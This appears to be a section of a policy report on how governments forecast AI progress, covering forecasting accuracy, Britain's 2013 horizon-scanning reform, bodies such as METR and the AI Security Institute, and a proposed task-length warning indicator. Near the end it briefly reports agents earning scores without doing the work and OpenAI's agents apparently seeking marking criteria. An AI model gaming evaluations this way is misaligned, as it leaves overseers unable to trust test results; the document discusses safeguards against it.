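Trends can also slow down. Singapore's planners noted that the computing power used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Growth continued after that, but more slowly. Another six years at the earlier pace would have required more than two million times as much computing power, which no company could have paid for.

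Models fitted to past data can also lose accuracy when the causes of events change. fp21 describes a task force that the CIA set up in 1994 to identify countries at risk of civil war, coups or other collapse. The fifth of countries that its model rated most at risk included 86% of the cases of instability from 1995 to 2004. That share fell to 35% when researchers applied the model to the following decade, because the causes of instability had changed.

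A trend in capability also doesn't show who will own the models or how schools will respond to them. Even with a perfect forecast of METR's time horizons, officials would have needed other methods to work out the consequences.

### Probability forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for resolvable questions, and the organisers score them when the answers are known. A common method is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the method heavily penalises confident mistakes.

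Probability forecasting can detect small changes in what informed people expect and show how sure they are. It also gives the feedback that Armstrong and colleagues found missing. In one study that fp21 cites, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and people with an hour of training were 41% more accurate. But this evidence mostly covers short-range forecasts. According to Muehlhauser, most questions in Philip Tetlock's best-known tournament were about events one to six months ahead.

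The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) applies the method to AI. It regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores forecasts from this panel and elsewhere over 18 months. Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in the table, which were more optimistic than most.

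| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
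| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were wrong because, after progress sped up in 2024, he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also expected a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% to rise later from 10% to 12%, when the same growth rate would have taken it from 10% to 20%.

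The LEAP panel seems to have expected a slowdown too. When its survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 207 days, it would reach eight hours about 500 days later, in September 2027. The median expert forecast 2030 for that milestone, and the median superforecaster forecast 2028.

These results are less damning than the table suggests. Most of the questions concern the same surge in capability, so the misses are not independent. Forecasters have done well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other benchmarks, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Although forecasters underestimated the technology,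 Todd adds that most correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Forecasters who give numbers can also learn of their mistakes quickly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. AI may make such forecasts cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on the institute's standing test.

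### Testing the causes of failure

Intellectual fashion explains much of what reached the lists, though it seems to affect whether a panel mentions AI more than how well the panel understands it. Japan's panels dropped AI when investors did, and picked it up again after deep learning had succeeded. But Britain began its project on brains and computers in 2002, when AI was still out of favour. In 2021, when AI was highly fashionable, the American council put it first among its technologies but missed general-purpose models.

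Thinking about robots misled SRI's analysts in 2008, who treated AI as a component that robots still lacked. The European list of 2019 had an entry for chatbots, separate from robots, yet its team still expected no general-purpose chatbot in the foreseeable future, so thinking about robots cannot explain that forecast. It did more harm to forecasts of consequences, such as whose work would change first, than to forecasts of dates.

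Averaging plausibly made Japan's forecasts too slow, because NISTEP's median dates hid the boldest answers. But the American council's forecasts were also too slow, although it did not average anyone's dates, and so were Todd's, although he was bolder than most of the panel. If nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, preserving minority views helps only when readers have a reason to take one of them seriously. In 2023, British experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to never, which preserved every view but did not help ministers choose between them.

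Publishing more often lets forecasters correct mistakes sooner, but it does not stop them from making them. In Japan, GPT-3 and ChatGPT both appeared between the surveys of 2019 and 2025. But the European Commission published a foresight report every year from 2020, and the first three presented AI mainly as something Europe should have more of. The LEAP panel is surveyed far more often than any government panel, and it still underestimated the pace of AI progress.

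Neglect of computing power and data is the most convincing explanation proposed for the failure to anticipate AI. The 2019 European team measured patents and publications and gave Europe the top rating for chatbots, just as computing power was becoming decisive. But attention to computing power was not enough by itself. Finland's researchers ranked dense processors first in the world in 2013 but did not connect them to AI, and Singapore's planners discussed the growth in training computation as an energy problem.

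Neither group linked computing power to what AI would be able to do. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models predicted text steadily better as developers increased the models' size, data and computing power. The Finns wrote too early to use this finding, but Singapore's planners could have.

None of these causes explains another frequent mistake, which was to imagine a separate program for every task. Japan's panels made this mistake in 2015, and the American council and the EU's AI Act made it in 2021. It was avoidable, since Ducatel and colleagues had identified systems that work across domains as a key issue in 2001. Extrapolation would not have corrected it, because rising performance in translation or image recognition does not show that one model will soon do both.

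### Whether accuracy is a fair test

Many practitioners would reject this comparison. The US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), whose committee also assessed Britain's Delta Scan, calls accuracy desirable but not necessarily required for a successful forecast. The consultant John Vanston argues that a forecast is valuable if it improves decisions, and that the best forecasts often don't come true because somebody acts on them. Gene Rowe and George Wright, specialists in the Delphi method whom Kott and Perconti cite, suggest that the consensus participants reach may be worth more than the forecast.

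Some evidence suggests that foresight has benefits that don't depend on accuracy. The US Coast Guard ran a scenario exercise in 1998, and according to fp21, some of the planning from it helped the service adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. fp21 also describes a study that compared the foresight practices of 70 firms in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Firms that did about as much foresight as they needed had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms that did somewhat too little or too much. This may be because well-run firms are good at both foresight and making money. But people who took part in New Zealand's 1997 health scenarios told researchers 20 years later that everyone had soon forgotten the scenarios.

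The objection is largely right for scenarios. Nobody should mark "Take-Off" wrong because the world turns out differently in 2030. But judging foresight by its usefulness requires showing that it improved decisions, and the seven governments have the least evidence on that point. Vanston's argument about forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true also applies only if somebody acted on them.

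The objection is much weaker for surveys and ranked lists. NISTEP publishes forecast years and the Finnish researchers ranked technologies by priority. Officials can use the dates and rankings only if they are roughly right.

Foresight may be best judged by a looser standard of accuracy. Kott and Perconti also asked whether each of their 81 statements pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still attracting investment, and 72 did. Finland's 2018 list gave no dates, but it did very well by this standard because neural networks were the right field to invest in. Britain's 2010 review did badly because it favoured the wrong approach to language, although it made no dated prediction about language models.

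## How foresight about advanced AI can be built into government

Better methods alone would not have helped the seven governments much, because most had no agreed way of turning a finding into a decision. Britain tried to create one in 2013, and there is a detailed public record of the attempt because several of the people involved explained their reasoning to Parliament.

### The British reform of 2013

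In 2012 Jeremy Heywood, then Cabinet Secretary and one of Britain's most senior civil servants, asked Jon Day to review horizon scanning across government. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which tests intelligence assessments before ministers rely on them. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) quotes his conclusion that there was "weak integration between departments and with the policy agenda". Day also thought ministers and officials were too busy with immediate problems to discuss something that might matter in 50 years.

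In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), Day said that analysts often chose their own subjects, wrote for nobody in particular and gave the finished report to policy staff with no arrangement for following it up. The Ministry of Defence, for example, produced a high-quality survey of global trends, but most of the government didn't know it existed. Day had expected to find too few trained people instead. An academic had told him that British governments had tried to revive horizon scanning nine or ten times, probably since the 1950s, and had failed every time.

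The new programme had two committees. Heywood chaired one for permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, and Day chaired one for directors. Five groups of officials from different departments, including one on emerging technologies, wrote papers of five or six pages for the committees. Day had considered a single central unit but thought it would be bureaucratic and prone to groupthink. He told MPs that the programme would have failed if it had little effect on policy by the end of 2014, but nobody said how to measure that effect. HM Government told the same inquiry that there was "no hard or fast mechanism" for testing whether horizon scanning worked.

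Andrew Miller, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, called the government's horizon scanning programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" because its new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. The committee's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014) also criticises weak oversight by ministers and the lack of a website. The MPs thought the Foresight programme had influenced policy too little because the Government Office for Science belonged to the business department and not to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

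In the government's reply, published in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), ministers saw no compelling reason to move the office, which benefited from being near the teams for science, universities and industry. But they had already merged its scanning team with the Cabinet Office's. They pointed out that the emerging technologies group now included outsiders such as the Royal Society and BP, and they declined to have the office regularly review each department's scanning. According to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014), the first papers came out that December, a year after Day had told MPs that publication was the default.

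The programme has since ended. By the government's own account, its clearest result was a group of directors from several departments who took up recommendations on scarce natural resources. Heywood's support gave the scanners senior readers, but it was a personal arrangement, and Day expected the programme's focus to depend largely on whoever was driving it. When the programme began, *Civil servants have built a telescope* (Ross, 2013) noted that the Cabinet Office had scrapped an earlier scanning team in 2010 and was rebuilding the capacity only three years later.

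One of Day's lessons survived in the criteria listed in the Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects*, which include a clear customer within government and a policy the project could inform. The customer can still ignore the result, though. The official descriptions of the 2013 programme set out who could commission work and who would challenge it, but did not require any department to respond to a finding.

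The MPs had more leverage than the horizon scanners because, by convention, the government replies to every select committee report. In this case it answered each recommendation within ten weeks. A similar rule for foresight would take little effort. A named minister would have to say publicly, within 60 days, whether the government accepts a finding and what it will do.

Other countries offer many models but no standard one. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a 2026 working paper, draws on 129 exercises held between 2020 and 2025. It describes practices that vary widely and difficulty interpreting early signals, and it calls for robust standards. Its summary names advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies and mentions AI only as a tool for analysis. A government that wants early warning about AI should therefore watch it separately,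 because a general scan must also cover every other field. Copying another country's unit is also risky. The OECD's *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation* uses the term "institutional mimicry" for copies that ignore local conditions.

### The bodies that already watch advanced AI

Three bodies now produce evidence about advanced AI that the older foresight units lacked. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, followed in December 2025 and covers subjects such as hacking, biology and autonomous behaviour. The government set up the institute without the power to make companies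 hand over models, so it depends on their cooperation. Some have let it test models before release.

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and about 30 countries nominate experts to advise him. An interim version came out before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, as the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report describes the evidence without recommending policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it, but it also means they have no specific recommendations to respond to.

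METR has seen the most of what happens inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data that Anthropic provided to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Five days after publication, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

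| Body | What it sees | Who controls access | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Models, some before release | The companies | Nobody, by law |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Nobody | Nobody |
| METR's company reviews | Internal data, and staff in some cases | The company, which can also redact | The company, if its own policy requires it |

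Britain's testers and foresight staff have already worked together on the 2026 scenarios, but no minister is required to reply to either group.

### Where the unit sits and who works in it

A foresight unit close to the head of government has readers who can act on its work. This is why the MPs wanted the Government Office for Science in the Cabinet Office, and why Singapore keeps its centre in the Prime Minister's Office. But the official who protects such a unit can also close it, as the US Director of National Intelligence did with the group behind *Global Trends*.

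Distance from the centre of government helps a foresight unit stay frank, and the unit can still have influence. HM Government credited Foresight, which sat in the business department, with a pivotal role in a £55 million investment in tests for infectious diseases. Two departments and a funding agency were ready to use that work. AI affects every department, so no single one is the obvious user of foresight about it, which strengthens the argument for a unit at the centre.

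Someone outside the unit should then judge its record. Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2014 that the scanners were the people "least able to judge" whether their work was going in the right direction. He was defending the choice of Day, a civil servant. For AI, a better judge would have a fixed term and report to Parliament, so that an embarrassed minister could not quietly replace them. Chambers reports that Bernard Jenkin, who chaired another Commons committee, raised a similar concern in 2013 when he questioned whether the programme should answer to the Cabinet Secretary rather than to the cabinet as a whole.

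When governments choose between generalists and AI specialists, they are partly choosing which kind of mistake to risk. In December 2013 the British emerging technologies group had members from 22 public bodies and none from outside government. They knew how tax offices, courts and hospitals worked, but possibly none of them followed machine learning research. Specialists follow that research but can still misjudge it. In 2019 a European team knew the latest network designs and still expected no general-purpose chatbot.

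The Bank of England leaves scanning to its separate business areas. The Bank's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* found in June 2025 that this served local needs well and used each area's expertise, but that the work was not always coordinated on shared issues. AI is a shared issue, so a small team of specialists should measure its progress for the whole government. Officials in each department are better placed to work out what the measurements mean for policies such as disability benefits.

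### What to publish and in what form

Some findings have to stay secret. A full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help an attacker do the same, and companies will share less if their competitors can read what they share. But partial publication can mislead. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

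A reader who had not seen those examples would have been too reassured. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing each conclusion with its date and degree of confidence, and by asking someone with full access to say whether the withheld evidence counts against that conclusion.

Scenarios and probabilities suit different questions, and a government can use both. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out a method that starts with scanning and forecasts from large groups of people, then uses scenarios to explore how risks might interact. For AI, forecasters could give probabilities for what models will be able to do by a certain date, since tests can later show whether they were right. Scenario writers could then describe what a country with such models would be like. To avoid false certainty, the government could publish the range of forecasts along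 with the forecasters' past accuracy.

### What delay costs

Reports published on a fixed cycle can be timed to inform decisions. Japan's survey feeds into a five-year plan, and *Global Trends* came out in time for a new president. Officials also know when to expect such reports, whereas constant updates are easy to ignore. However, fixed cycles work less well the faster the subject changes.

For AI, the Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 23 months:

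720 minutes ÷ 4 minutes = 180

log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5 doublings

23 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3.1 months per doubling

The office's first full set of AI scenarios came out 15 months after the date on its cover. At the rate above, the time horizon would grow during such a delay by a factor of

2^(15/3.1) ≈ 30

A report that described models able to do four-minute tasks would reach its readers when models could do two-hour tasks. Over a five-year cycle, task length would grow by a factor of about 760,000. Starting from 12 hours, that implies a task of more than 4,500 years of full-time work. This figure is meaningless as a forecast, but it shows that a survey every five years cannot keep track of anything that changes this quickly.

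The calculation uses only two points, and METR's range for the second is 5.3 to 66 hours. If the first is right, the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.6 months, and a 15-month delay would mean growth by a factor of 17 to 90. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that "extremely noisy" is meant literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

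An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, supports the fast estimate. Its horizon of about five hours in November 2025 gives a doubling time of 3.2 months from the same starting point. But an annex to the scenarios uses an older doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the horizon would grow about 4-fold in 15 months and 380-fold in five years, so a 15-month delay would still matter, but much less than at the faster pace.

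The tasks are also mostly in software. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but starting from different levels, and the agents it tests do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is changing courts or hospitals.

Testing is not the main source of delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and even at the fast rate the time horizon grows by only about 11% in two weeks. A sensible compromise would be to update a few measurements every quarter and rewrite the scenarios every two years, or sooner if a measurement passes an agreed threshold.

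### Turning a scenario into a forecast

The Government Office for Science advises users of its scenarios to ask what they would need to "measure and monitor" to know which future is approaching, but leaves the answer to them. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete would be a good start, because it helps to tell the three paths in the scenarios apart. In the scenarios, if progress continues at its present rate, AI systems will by 2030 be completing tasks that could take an experienced person "a month or longer". If progress slows, they will manage only tasks that take days, and if it takes off, they will pursue goals over any length of time.

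The sentence isn't yet resolvable. It doesn't say how often the system must succeed or on what work, and "by 2030" could mean the start of the year or the end. METR's existing tasks can't settle it either, because a month of work is about 160 hours and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16. A resolvable version might look like this:

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Success on 40 new, secret tasks that each took a qualified person at least 160 hours: 20 in software and 20 in other office work, such as a procurement or a policy evaluation |
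| Threshold | One model completes at least 10 of the 20 tasks in each group, with no human help after the instructions |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029 |
| Tester and judge | The AI Security Institute runs the test, and independent examiners mark the results |
| Forecast | A panel gives a probability every quarter, and the unit publishes the range |
| Early warning | A model passes the same test with 40-hour tasks |
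| Response to the early warning | Within 60 days, ministers publish how their plans for tax revenue, unemployment and cyber defence would fare in "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" |
| Response to the threshold | Departments stop using the two slow-progress scenarios as their minimum, and the science minister reports to Parliament on what powers the government lacks |

The test is affordable. If each of the 40 tasks takes one person 160 hours at £100 an hour, the human comparison costs £640,000. The test is also fairly crude, because a model that completes 10 of 20 tasks might have a true success rate of anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Separate results for the two groups would at least show whether AI had become capable of long projects in general or only of long programming projects.

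METR's trend gives forecasters a starting point for the software half. The horizon has to double about 3.7 times to grow from 12 hours to 160. It would reach 160 hours in early 2027 at the fast rate and in spring 2028 at the slow one, both well before the deadline. The half about long office projects is much harder to forecast because nobody has a comparable series of measurements for them.

The early warning would give about 6 months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one, because going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings. A department can test its plans in that time, but Parliament would struggle to pass a complicated law.

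### Objections

False alarms are almost certain if a government checks often enough. Suppose a quarterly test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed a line. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Requiring a second set of tasks to agree with the first would make a false alarm less likely and take only a few more weeks. If the two sets' errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 5%, but the same people would probably write both sets, so the errors would overlap. The first response should therefore take little effort and be easy to reverse, like the one in the table. Publishing an unnecessary stress test would take some of ministers' time, but a false alarm that closes a company's product could discredit the whole system.

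Political capture is harder to prevent. A government can suppress a report, appoint loyal examiners or move a threshold once a model has crossed it. If it has to set the test, the threshold and the publication date in advance, it can do these things only in the open. A parliamentary majority could still abolish the arrangement. Companies can capture the process too, since testers who need a company's permission to examine its models have a reason to avoid criticizing it. A legal right of access would remove that reason but also make the testers look more like regulators, and engineers might then speak to them less freely.

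A warning system could also lead to premature rules, either tied to a technical design that developers soon abandon or imposed before anyone knows how to comply. The proposal above reduces this risk by measuring what a model can do, whatever its design, and by requiring analysis before legislation. Other critics will rightly object that analysis does not stop a dangerous model. A government that wants the power to halt a release should legislate for it before any alarm, while there is time to debate when ministers may use it.

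Companies will have reasons to manipulate the indicator, because a high score attracts investors and a low one may postpone awkward questions. A developer could train a model on similar tasks to raise its score, or submit a weaker model than the one its own staff use to lower it. When METR tests open models, it uses companies that do not store its private tasks. Its reviewers also look for runs in which an agent earned the score without doing the work. The British testers would need the same precautions and a right to test models that companies use only internally.

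The models themselves may also look for the marking criteria, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July 2026, so the examiners should keep the criteria on computers that the models being tested cannot reach.
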